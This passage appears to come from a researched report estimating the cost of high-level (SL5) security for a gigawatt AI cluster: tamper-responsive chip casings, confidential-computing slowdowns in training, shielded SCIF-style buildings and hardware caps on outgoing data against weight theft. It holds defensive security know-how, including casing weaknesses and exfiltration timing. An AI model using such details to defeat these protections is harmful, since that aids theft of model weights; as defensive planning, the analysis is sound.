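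One way to detect tampering is to run a fine conductive mesh through the casing's walls and continuously measure its electrical properties. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes the measurement and triggers the erasure. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes. The sensors have to keep working when someone unplugs the machine, so the casing needs a battery. Another approach derives the secret key from the physical properties of the casing, so that damage to the casing destroys the key. This approach needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow against some attacks unless sensors are also running.

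Companies have sold small devices of this kind for decades. Hardware security modules are sealed units that hold cryptographic keys for banks and other organisations, and some erase the keys when opened. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest physical rating under FIPS 140, the American government standard for such equipment. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model.

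The prices of certified modules would be only a loose check on the cost of a casing for an AI chip. They also cover the module's processor, software and certification, which would make the estimate too high, but an AI accelerator is much harder to enclose, which would make it too low. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which the casing has to let out without letting a probe in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, and that nobody has tested the established methods extensively on chips used for AI training.

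Engineers can handle the heat in two ways. They can place the barrier between the chip and its cooling plate, but the barrier must then be very thin and conduct heat very well. Or they can put the cooling plate inside the casing and bring liquid through the wall. Pipes make holes in the barrier, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of liquid inside the casing that passes its heat to a second loop outside it. This adds a heat exchanger to each casing.

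At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to turn the idea into a product. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h said it develops enclosures for AI hardware that prevent nanometre-scale modifications to a chip. Buyers have no ready way to check a company's own claims of this kind because, as Petrie and colleagues observe, no existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips.

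The closest figure to a unit price comes from an early prototype. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. Everything else in the unit would therefore cost less than $2,500. The prototype wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements, and the report left open whether a sufficiently secure version would give buyers less computing power for their money.

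MIRI estimates that shielding, a much simpler barrier, would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or $61 to $260 per accelerator. An assumed cost of $1,000 per accelerator for a tamper-responsive casing falls between this estimate and the higher comparison. The $1,000 is a placeholder that a manufacturer's quotation should replace.

Even an expensive casing may not stop the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best casings now available, though they found it difficult to estimate how much each device would cost to break. A company would still need guards and a secure building, and if it trusted those enough, it could protect the machines themselves more simply. Petrie and colleagues expect that early systems might rely on locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors that trigger a memory wipe. This would be much cheaper per chip, but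 security would depend heavily on the people watching the cameras.

### Paying once and paying for every chip

Suppose the one-off redesign costs $500 million, five times the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's research budget, to allow for production engineering, testing and certification. Spread over one million chips, the redesign adds $500 to the cost of each.

Casings are a per-chip cost because each one needs its own mesh, sensors, battery and assembly. At the assumed $1,000 each, casings for 500,000 accelerators cost $500 million. Mass production would lower the price per casing, but never to nearly zero, as can happen with the per-chip share of a one-time design cost.

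| Protected chips | Redesign cost per chip | Total redesign cost | Total cost of casings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $500 million | $100 million |
| 500,000 | $1,000 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 million | $500 | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 5 million | $100 | $500 million | $5 billion |

The reference cluster is close to the second row. The server vendor Exxact lists a machine with eight B200 accelerators at about $335,000, or roughly $41,900 per accelerator including its share of the server. At that price, $22 billion buys about 525,000 accelerators. A gigawatt of the newer Vera Rubin generation holds about 256,000, because each one uses more power. Putting the same $1,000 casing on each of those would cost about half as much in total.

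Casings for the 500,000 accelerators add 1.25% to the cost of the $40 billion cluster. If the manufacturer sells one million protected chips, the cluster's share of the redesign cost is $250 million, which adds another 0.6%.

The developer's share of the redesign cost depends on whether other customers want the same chip. If the manufacturer puts the feature into its standard product, buyers with no interest in SL5 help to pay for it. This is plausible for memory isolation and attestation, because banks, hospitals and governments already have reasons to want confidential computing. If the manufacturer makes a special version for one developer, that developer would pay the whole $500 million, and perhaps a premium for interrupting normal production. Even then, the redesign would cost 1.25% as much as one reference cluster.

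Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that the industry would tolerate extra costs of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required the protection, and 20% with high-level support. For the reference cluster, that is $400 million to $800 million, $2 billion and $8 billion, respectively. The assumed casings and a shared redesign would together cost $750 million, near the top of the 1% to 2% range.

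These assumptions could be wrong by a large factor without changing the scale of the answer. If each casing cost $10,000, ten times the assumed price, casings for 500,000 accelerators would cost $5 billion. They would cost $100 billion only at $200,000 each, nearly five times the cost of an accelerator and its share of the server.

### Repairing sealed machines

A casing that nobody may open is a problem in a cluster where, as Guo and Tomlinson found, hardware fails every day. Petrie and Aarne would prefer to keep sealed units closed for security, and they name how often units need maintenance as one of the main uncertainties about whether their design is practical.

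A casing around a whole rack is quicker to design than one fitted closely to each chip, and engineers can reuse it for other hardware. But the more accelerators a casing contains, the sooner one of them is likely to fail. If, for illustration, 5% of accelerators failed and needed physical attention each year, a rack of 72 would have only a 2.5% chance of getting through a year without a failure. An intruder who opens a rack-sized casing also reaches 72 accelerators instead of one.

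One solution is to install more accelerators than the job needs and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in NVIDIA's cabinets, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

Leaving failed parts in place is expensive, however. At a 5% yearly failure rate with no repairs, about 7% of the accelerators would be out of action on average over three years. On $22 billion of servers, that's $1.6 billion of idle equipment. At a 1% failure rate, it would be about $330 million. An ordinary buyer avoids most of this loss by having failed parts replaced, often at the vendor's expense. Exxact's listed price, for example, includes a three-year warranty on parts and labour. But a vendor might not honour such a warranty on a machine it isn't allowed to open.

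Replacing failed units under supervision would be much cheaper. At the 5% rate, 500,000 accelerators produce 25,000 failures a year, or about 68 a day. Suppose each repair takes two vetted people two hours at $100 an hour each, and uses one $1,000 casing. Repairs would then cost $10 million a year for labour and $25 million for casings. By Epoch AI's conversion factor of 0.24 between purchase price and yearly cost, $35 million a year is equivalent to about $146 million of additional servers. These figures exclude the replacement accelerators, which an unprotected cluster would also need.

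The savings come with a security risk, because staff handle the protected hardware and install a part from outside 68 times a day. If each casing holds a single accelerator, they can replace the failed unit with one sealed at a trusted factory, without opening a casing on site. With rack-sized casings, every repair exposes all the other accelerators inside, so the operator would have to erase the secrets stored on them before the repair and check the whole rack before it rejoined the training run.

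False alarms are a reason to use larger, and therefore fewer, casings. A sensor set off by vibration or a temperature change rather than an attack erases the keys of a healthy machine, and losing one machine can halt a training run. If each of 500,000 casings gave just one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have about 137 a day. To limit the cluster to one a month, each casing would have to average more than 41,000 years between false alarms. With one casing per rack, the cluster would have about 7,000 casings, and each would have to average about 580 years.

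To demonstrate reliability like that, manufacturers would have to run thousands of casings on working accelerators, because testing a few prototypes for a few months isn't enough. The results would also provide the failure rates that estimators currently have to assume. Until then, the cost of protected chips depends more on how often casings need replacing than on the price of each one.

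## The cost of slower training

On the reference cluster, making up for the training speed lost to encryption would probably cost more than the casings and the chip redesign combined. Tests on machines with eight accelerators imply a cost of $4 billion to $11 billion for training that updates all of a model's weights. A study that imitated encryption in software implies about $300 billion, but its results show why nobody would build a cluster that way.

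### Converting lost speed into money

Suppose an unprotected cluster completes one unit of training per day. If protection reduces its throughput by a fraction s, a protected cluster of the same size completes 1 − s units per day. The company then needs 1/(1 − s) protected clusters to keep its original schedule. It would have bought one cluster anyway, so the extra compute is 1/(1 − s) − 1 = s/(1 − s) clusters.

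Some studies instead report how much longer a training step takes. If every step takes k times as long, the company needs k clusters, so the extra compute is k − 1. The two formulas agree because a k-fold slowdown removes a fraction 1 − 1/k of the throughput.

Since extra accelerators need a network, a building and power too, the result applies to the full $40 billion.

| Slowdown | Extra compute | Cost on the reference cluster |
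|---|---|---|
| 7% of throughput lost | 7.5% | $3.0 billion |
| 20% of throughput lost | 25% | $10 billion |
| 50% of throughput lost | 100% | $40 billion |
| Steps take 8 times as long | 700% | $280 billion |

A claim that training is "50% slower" is therefore ambiguous. If steps take 50% longer, the extra compute costs $20 billion, but if throughput falls by 50%, it costs $40 billion.

The formula assumes that each added accelerator contributes as much as the existing ones. This assumption is reasonable for a small slowdown but not for an eightfold one, because a larger cluster has more data to exchange.

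### Where the time goes

Arithmetic inside a protected accelerator runs at almost full speed because the numbers there are unencrypted. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that the slowdown occurs when data or a command crosses an encrypted link. They tested machines for Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential mode.

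One such link connects the accelerator to the server's ordinary processor. The accelerator can't read the processor's protected memory, so software encrypts the data and copies it to a shared area called a bounce buffer, from which the accelerator fetches and decrypts it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that this path carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each Blackwell accelerator, compared with more than 50 without protection. The path is slow because only one processor core at a time encrypts data for each accelerator.

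Bulk transfers over this link are rare in training, so the effect is small. They happen, for example, when the cluster reloads a saved copy of the model after a failure. Filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 accelerator would take about 18 seconds instead of 4. Even if a failure forced a reload every hour, training would take only 0.4% longer.

Commands are a bigger problem than data on this link. The processor starts each small program on the accelerator with a separate command, and a training step can need hundreds or thousands of them. Asad and Grunseid found that one command took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording a fixed sequence of commands, which the accelerator replays on a single instruction. In a test program that imitated a model generating text, recording the whole sequence cut the slowdown from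 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Accelerators in the same machine exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. Encryption reduced NVLink's capacity by 11% to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests, depending on the transfer method. It slowed short messages more, raising their typical delay from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Blackwell's confidential mode also prevents the switch that connects the accelerators from adding up their results and sending back the total, as it normally would. The switch isn't a trusted component on Blackwell, so the accelerators can't send it unencrypted numbers. They have to do the addition themselves and exchange more data with each other.

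Traffic between servers, including those in different racks, also takes a longer path. Without protection, a network card can read directly from an accelerator's memory. Blackwell's confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to travel through the ordinary processors at both ends.

### One exchange of gradients

Training on many accelerators needs the links between them at every step, whereas inference on a single accelerator uses only its link to the processor. In the simplest arrangement, each accelerator holds a complete copy of the model and works on different training examples. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers used to correct each weight. The accelerators must combine their gradients before changing any weights, or their copies of the model would diverge.

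Suppose three accelerators form a ring, and each divides its gradient into three parts. In the first round, each sends one part to its neighbour, which adds the matching part of its own gradient. In the second, each passes on the sum it has just computed, and the next accelerator adds its own part. Every accelerator now holds the finished total for a different part. In two more rounds, they pass these totals around the ring until all three have the complete result. With n accelerators, the exchange takes 2(n − 1) rounds.

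Encryption adds work at both ends of every transfer. The sender encrypts the data and computes an authentication tag, a short code that reveals whether anyone has changed the data on the way. The receiver checks the tag and decrypts the data before it can add anything. Even an accelerator that only forwards a finished total has to decrypt it and re-encrypt it for its neighbour.

Each of the n accelerators sends and receives once per round, so it performs 4(n − 1) encryption or decryption operations per exchange. That is 8 operations with three accelerators, 12 with four and 28 with eight.

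This count comes from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They also found that a model can need many exchanges per training step, because the software starts sending the first corrections while the accelerator is still computing the rest. GPT-2-XL, a small language model by current standards, needed 142 exchanges per step. On four accelerators, each would perform 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step. Without encryption, the exchanges accounted for at most 2.6% of the training time, because most of them ran at the same time as the arithmetic.

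### From under 7% to eight times slower

Lee and colleagues found that encryption made training steps on four accelerators 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. By the formula, the average slowdown would cost $307 billion on the reference cluster, and the GPT-2-XL slowdown would cost $1.6 trillion.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives a much smaller number for the generation before Blackwell. Throughput fell by less than 7% for most requests to a language model, which would cost less than $3 billion. For a model with 70 billion weights, the loss on an H100 was too small to measure because the accelerator did so much arithmetic for each transfer.

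The workload explains much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues ran inference on one accelerator, so no data crossed a link between accelerators. Lee and colleagues studied training, where those links carried the whole gradient at every step. Their GPT-2-XL test was especially unfavourable because memory limits allowed each accelerator only one training example per step, which left little computation between gradient exchanges.

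The other major difference is how the encryption worked. Zhu and colleagues switched on NVIDIA's confidential mode. When Lee and colleagues did their study, NVIDIA hadn't released a driver for confidential training across several accelerators, so they wrote programs that encrypted the traffic on the accelerators' general-purpose cores. Part of calculating an authentication tag has to be done in sequence, which is slow on a chip designed for parallel work. Lee and colleagues divided the data into chunks to speed this up, but the cores still did work that dedicated circuits could have done.

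On a single H100, the programs' running times were within 16% of those in NVIDIA's confidential mode. This check couldn't cover traffic between accelerators. Hopper's confidential mode for eight accelerators doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, so the eightfold slowdown applies to a system that NVIDIA never sold.

Better software greatly reduced the slowdown, even on this unsuitable hardware. Lee and colleagues cut the number of transfers per step from 145 to 9 by collecting the GPT-2-XL gradients into larger batches. Steps on four accelerators then took 3.03 times as long as without encryption, which would still cost $81 billion on the reference cluster. In another test, they divided the weights of a GPT-2 model between two accelerators instead of giving each a full copy. Encryption then lengthened training by only 21%, which would cost $8.4 billion. Developers of frontier models have to divide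 the weights anyway, because the models are too large for one accelerator's memory.

Spending the $307 billion wouldn't recover the lost speed. When Lee and colleagues moved from four accelerators to eight, the average slowdown rose from 8.68 times to 16 times. Assuming unprotected accelerators lose little speed by working together, four protected ones together ran at about 46% of the speed of a single unprotected one and eight at about 50%, so doubling the equipment added little speed.

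Adding encryption to unsuitable hardware would cost $280 billion if it slowed training eightfold. The $500 million assumed earlier for a chip redesign is less than 0.2% of that, so any sensible buyer would pay for the redesign or buy accelerators that already encrypt their links in hardware.

### What Blackwell changed

Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, they work at "(near) line speeds". Working software came later than the hardware. A user in the same thread initially couldn't get NVLink to work in confidential mode on an eight-accelerator machine, but later confirmed that a newer driver fixed the problem.

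NVIDIA's performance claims are for inference. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance on the B300, a later Blackwell accelerator, but gives no figures for training. Its table shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 settings for a model with 397 billion weights. The loss was 2% or less in only two settings, so 98% is close to the best case.

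Asad and Grunseid's inference results broadly agree with NVIDIA's. They measured losses of 1% to 3% on B200 accelerators with carefully adapted software. But with unmodified software, one model on a single accelerator lost up to 39% of its throughput, because the software that schedules requests had to wait for each piece of output to reach the processor before starting the next.

Such differences may also explain why tests of the same chip disagree. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on one H100, far above the 7% that Zhu and colleagues considered typical. A single percentage loss for confidential computing means little unless the reader knows which model and software were tested.

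The best evidence for training comes from Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, and Tinfoil. Both are small companies that sell confidential AI services, so they would benefit from reporting small slowdowns. This makes the large slowdowns they report for training more believable.

Asad and Grunseid trained two models from their own company on eight B200 GPUs. A training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it. They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only part of the network for each token.

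Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

| Source | Training test | Accelerators | Slowdown | Cost on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8 B200 | Steps 11% longer | $4.4 billion |
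| Asad and Grunseid | Ordinary model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | Steps 13% longer | $5.3 billion |
| Asad and Grunseid | Same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | Steps 24% longer | $9.7 billion |
| Verma and Drean | Full fine-tuning, 31 billion weights | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 18.0% of throughput lost | $8.8 billion |
| Verma and Drean | Full fine-tuning, 70 billion weights | 8 B300 | 21.0% of throughput lost | $10.6 billion |
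| Verma and Drean | LoRA, 70 billion weights | 8 B300 | 29.7% of throughput lost | $16.9 billion |
| Verma and Drean | LoRA, 31 billion weights | 8 H200 (Hopper) | 32.3% of throughput lost | $19.1 billion |

The LoRA results are a poor guide to frontier training. LoRA reduces the arithmetic in each step but leaves much of the coordination between processor and accelerators, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. Pre-training does far more arithmetic per step, so its slowdown should be closer to those at the top of the table, as long as traffic between racks doesn't add much delay.

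The result for 8-bit numbers is doubtful for another reason. Developers use shorter numbers to make training faster, but in this test unprotected steps took slightly longer with 8-bit numbers, at 14.5 seconds instead of 13.95, so the setup was probably not well tuned. Asad and Grunseid's explanation for the larger loss is still plausible. If the arithmetic gets faster and the traffic between accelerators doesn't shrink, encryption takes up a larger share of each step.

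Each of Verma and Drean's training results also comes from only one run with protection and one without, so a difference of a few percentage points between two of their tests may be due to chance.

### How much of the loss is permanent

Asad and Grunseid attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypted traffic between accelerators and call it a hardware floor, which would mean that better software couldn't remove it. But Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, even though Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, so most of that delay must come from something other than encrypting the traffic. They suspect that the accelerator's firmware has to do some preparation before each exchange.

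Asad and Grunseid's own numbers also suggest that the lower link speed probably isn't the whole explanation for the slowdown. If accelerators spend a fraction f of each step waiting for a link, and the link becomes m times slower, the step takes 1 + f(m − 1) times as long. In their test on four B200s, the speed of combining data across accelerators fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which makes m about 1.19. For this alone to make a step 13% longer, f would have to be about 70%, which seems too high for a well-tuned training run.

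NVIDIA could reduce the firmware delay in a later release without changing the chip. Verma and Drean expect the slow commands from the processor to be fixable, but they regard the loss of addition in the switch as a more basic consequence of Blackwell's design.

Confidential mode also makes this kind of tuning harder. It disables the tools that record what each program on the accelerator is doing, since an attacker could use the same measurements to infer secrets. Engineers would have to do much of their tuning on unprotected machines with a model that isn't secret, and hope the results hold on protected ones.

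### Rubin's promises

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin extends encryption from eight accelerators to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it covers every connection among the rack's 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models", but nobody appears to have published an independent test.

Faster links won't necessarily reduce the loss. Rubin doubles Blackwell's NVLink capacity to 3.6 terabytes per second per accelerator, but its peak arithmetic speed for inference is two and a half times Blackwell's, according to VentureBeat. If arithmetic speed for training rises similarly, accelerators will spend a larger share of each step waiting for data, and any delay on the links will matter more.

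A buyer should also find out whether Rubin's switches can still add up results in confidential mode. NVIDIA says this feature can shorten some parallel calculations by up to 20%, so they would take up to 25% longer without it. If those calculations filled the entire training step, which they wouldn't in practice, losing the feature would cost up to $10 billion.

### Traffic between racks

A search found no published measurement of confidential training on more than eight accelerators. At Blackwell prices, the reference cluster has about 525,000 accelerators. The tests in the table each ran on a single machine, so they leave out the traffic between servers and racks that a large training run depends on.

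This traffic could become the most expensive part of the slowdown. Suppose accelerators spend 10% of each unprotected step waiting for data from other servers. If confidential mode sends that data through the ordinary processors at a fifth of the normal speed, the formula gives a step that is 40% longer and a cost of $16 billion. If dedicated circuits encrypt the data instead and the transfer takes 10% longer, the step is 1% longer and the cost is $0.4 billion.

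The detour slows training more when the network is faster. NVIDIA gives each Rubin accelerator 1.6 terabits per second of network capacity, or 200 gigabytes per second. A detour limited to 10 gigabytes per second, as on Blackwell, would be 20 times slower. If waiting on the network still took up 10% of each training step without the detour, steps would take 2.9 times as long with it, and the extra compute would cost $76 billion.

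An industry standard lets a protected system exchange encrypted data directly with an attached device, without the detour through a bounce buffer, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The accelerator, the processor, and any switch between them all have to support it. Asad and Grunseid expect that network cards could also use direct transfers again if they joined the protected system, but the machine they tested lacked the necessary hardware and driver support.

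NVIDIA's network card for Rubin can encrypt traffic between accelerators in different racks, and the company promises "near-native network performance". But the card receives that traffic unencrypted, and the draft SL5 standard requires data to be encrypted before it leaves the accelerator if the host could access it. A buyer would therefore need to bring the card inside the protected boundary or encrypt the data before it reaches the card.

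Training across several sites is a harder problem. The draft limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave over a network, and anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. They mention one speculative exception, in which sites would train separately and combine their gradients once a day by exchanging physical media. A company planning to spread a run over several sites would probably have to build one larger site instead.

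A developer could replace much of this guesswork with a fairly cheap test: running the same training job with and without protection on eight racks, which would measure the traffic between racks for the first time. The racks, with 576 accelerators in total, cost about $32 million at MIRI's price, and the developer could later use them in the full cluster. An error of five percentage points in the estimated length of a training step changes the estimated cost of the reference cluster by $2 billion, more than 60 times the price of the racks.

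## The cost of shielded buildings and trusted suppliers

Encryption doesn't stop a spy from picking up a cluster's electrical signals or tampering with a part before delivery. Shielded buildings block the signals and would probably add $1 billion to $13 billion to the cost of the reference cluster. Inspecting parts and replacing Chinese components would probably cost between a few hundred million dollars and a few billion. New chip plants can cost hundreds of billions, but most of that money goes toward making chips for other customers.

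### Rooms built for intelligence secrets

American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The US Department of Defense's design manual, *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), defines a SCIF as an accredited area, room or building where people store, use, process or discuss such material. A government directive, ICD 705, sets the rules for building one, and the draft SL5 standard adapts those rules for AI.

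The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which can hold protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Every machine on the protected network and every desk from which staff use it must be in a Red Zone. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. The draft forbids windows unless a safety code requires them. Each entrance has two interlocking doors to stop intruders from following employees in. If protected material is accessible inside the zone, as it presumably would be in a working data hall, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

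For TEMPEST protection, a Red Zone has radio-frequency shielding and equipment that smooths the power supply. Racks that process the weights need a second shield that weakens signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues list the required strength as an open question, so a later version may accept a weaker and cheaper shield.

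The draft requires hardened conduit with alarms for any cable that carries data from the Weight Enclave out of a Red Zone, even to the next building. An ordinary SCIF needs such conduit only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. If a gigawatt cluster fills several buildings and each is its own Red Zone, the rule covers the whole training network between them. At an assumed $1,000 per foot, 100,000 feet of this conduit would cost $100 million.

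The draft also requires an air gap, meaning the protected network has no connection to outside networks. Training data arrives in a physically separate staging area, where the company screens it before moving it inside. The company may connect its own protected sites with encrypted links, but each link needs two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

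### The cap on outgoing data

The protected network still has to connect the Weight Enclave to the company's researchers. The draft therefore requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave, whatever the software does. If the weights take up W bytes and the limit is r bits per second, copying them out takes at least 8W / r seconds. A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it out at 1 megabit per second takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

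| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Data that can leave per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 10.8 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 108 gigabytes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 10.8 terabytes |

These times are for a thief who can use the whole link and copies every bit. A thief who accepted a less accurate model could store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut 185 days to 46. The company should therefore base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing. The draft says the limit should depend on the model's size and the company's view of the threat, but doesn't set a number.

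The limiting device should be a negligible expense on a $40 billion project. The cap's main drawback is the work it prevents. At about four bytes per token, 10.8 gigabytes a day is 2.7 billion tokens of text, which should be plenty for progress reports and test results from a training run. An inference service with many users could reach the limit much sooner. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that such a service could discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the answers.

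The cap does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or a signal from leaking through the wall, so the company still has to pay for doors, guards and shielding.

### Prices for secure rooms

Published prices for SCIFs are mostly for offices. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), a guide from the advisory firm Plante Moran, gives about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, from the trade magazine Area Development, gives $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Both are total prices, so they include the cost of an ordinary room.

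The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts with the price of an ordinary office building and multiplies it by factors for size, shielding, location and threat. For a shielded SCIF of at least 50,000 square feet in the United States, the extra construction costs 1.4 times as much as the office. Shielding accounts for 1.0 of that 1.4, the other requirements for a room of that size for 0.3, and labour conditions for 0.1. For a similar SCIF that needs only soundproofing, the extra construction costs 0.7 times as much as the office, so full shielding doubles the extra cost.

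The model then adds 0.9 to 1.3 times the office price for security labour. Much of this pays for people to watch the builders so that nobody plants a device in the walls. Plante Moran notes that everyone working on a SCIF must be a US citizen and that some roles need a security clearance, which leaves fewer contractors to choose from.

In the Corps's worked example, an ordinary office costs $252.40 per square foot. At that price, a large shielded SCIF would cost an extra $353 per square foot for construction and $227 to $328 for security labour, or $581 to $681 in total. Including the office itself, the cost is $833 to $934 per square foot. This is near the top of the newer commercial ranges even though the prices are from 2012, probably because many SCIFs in those ranges have less shielding.

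The model was only a planning tool, and it expired in 2014. According to Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, the government updated ICD 705 in March 2025 with stronger requirements for radio-frequency shielding, and one law firm called the update the largest change in 15 years. The SL5 draft cites a technical specification from 2020, so a later version that adopted the new rules would probably cost more to meet. Defence contractors are upgrading their own rooms over the same few years, so an AI company would compete with them for specialist builders.

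### From an office to a gigawatt

To apply these prices to the reference cluster, suppose its buildings cover 4 million square feet and construction prices have doubled since 2012. Shielding would then add about $1,160 to $1,360 per square foot, or $4.6 billion to $5.5 billion in total. If only the data halls need shielding and they take up a quarter of the floor area, the extra cost falls to between $1.2 billion and $1.4 billion.

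The same guidance can produce a much larger estimate, $30 billion to $35 billion. The Corps's factors add up to between 2.3 and 2.7 times the price of an ordinary building. Multiplying the $13 billion cost of the reference cluster's building, land, power and cooling equipment by these factors gives this range.

| Method | Extra cost | Overhead on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Price per square foot, data halls only | $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion | 3% to 3.5% |
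| Price per square foot, whole floor area | $4.6 billion to $5.5 billion | 12% to 14% |
| Doubling the entire $13 billion | $13 billion | 32.5% |
| Corps's office factors applied to the $13 billion | $30 billion to $35 billion | 75% to 88% |

The last method almost certainly overestimates the cost. $13 billion for 4 million square feet is $3,250 per square foot, more than three times the price of an expensive SCIF. Most of the difference is the cost of transformers, generators and chillers, which an office doesn't have. Shielding a hall doesn't make a generator 2.3 times as expensive, particularly if the generator is in a Black Zone outside the shield.

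The price per square foot could still be too low, because a data hall needs far more power and cooling than an office. One gigawatt spread over 4 million square feet is 250 watts per square foot, compared with perhaps 5 watts in an office. The power has to enter through filters that block signals, and nearly all of it has to leave as heat. Each cable, pipe and air duct makes a hole in the shield that engineers have to treat separately. Liquid cooling helps, since water carries away much more heat than air through an opening of the same size, but nobody has published the price of doing this for a gigawatt.

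Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether separate Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire-suppression systems. If they can't, the company would have to duplicate expensive equipment, and the cost would move towards the higher figures in the table.

Government price lists can't yet be used to estimate the cost of a shielded data hall. DoD (2026) bases each average price in its construction guide on at least three recent projects of the same type, and warns that the averages may not suit buildings with unusual requirements. The averages also exclude cybersecurity and the installation of intrusion alarms. A search found no published price for a shielded data hall, so an estimator would need an engineering firm to design and price one, including its filters and cooling pipes.

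Until then, doubling the building's cost is a reasonable upper test. It would raise the price of the reference cluster from $40 billion to $53 billion. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, cites a construction cost of about $10 million per megawatt, so doubling it would add $10 billion for a gigawatt. Shielding would have to cost 7.7 times as much as the original building to add $100 billion. That multiple is nearly three times the Corps's highest total factor for a large shielded SCIF in the United States.

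A dollar spent on the building also adds less to yearly costs than a dollar spent on servers, because buildings last longer. Epoch AI calculates yearly cost as 13% of the upfront cost for a facility and 24% for servers. An extra $13 billion of construction therefore costs about $1.7 billion a year, compared with $3.1 billion for the same amount spent on servers. The company can keep the shielded hall when it replaces the accelerators inside, provided the next generation doesn't need different pipes and cables through the walls.

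### A check against classified data centres

Amazon has announced a project that gives a rough check on these figures. It plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, divided among its regions for Top Secret, Secret and sensitive unclassified work. The average is about $38 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than the unprotected reference cluster costs.

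This suggests that classified AI data centres don't cost several times as much as ordinary ones, though their security may still add to the cost. If Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts refers to the power of whole sites, the figure to compare against is $30 billion per gigawatt for ordinary sites, which leaves about $8 billion per gigawatt for security and any other differences. Amazon will also install its own Trainium chips alongside NVIDIA's, and savings from cheaper chips could offset the cost of a more expensive building.

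Amazon doesn't say how much of the capacity will be in the Top Secret regions. If most of it is for unclassified work, the average is little help in estimating the cost of SCIF construction. Amazon also doesn't claim that the sites will meet SL5. A breakdown of the $50 billion by region would be one of the most useful figures an estimator could get.

### Offices and guards

SCIF prices apply more directly to the offices where researchers work. If 2,000 employees need access to the protected network and each takes up 150 square feet, they need 300,000 square feet of space. At $500 to $1,000 per square foot, that would cost $150 million to $300 million, including what an ordinary office would cost anyway. This is less than 1% of the cost of the reference cluster. Working without phones, wireless devices or video calls may be a bigger drawback than the expense.

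Guards and escorts are a recurring cost. Only people with the highest clearance in the draft's own vetting system may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, needs a continuous escort.

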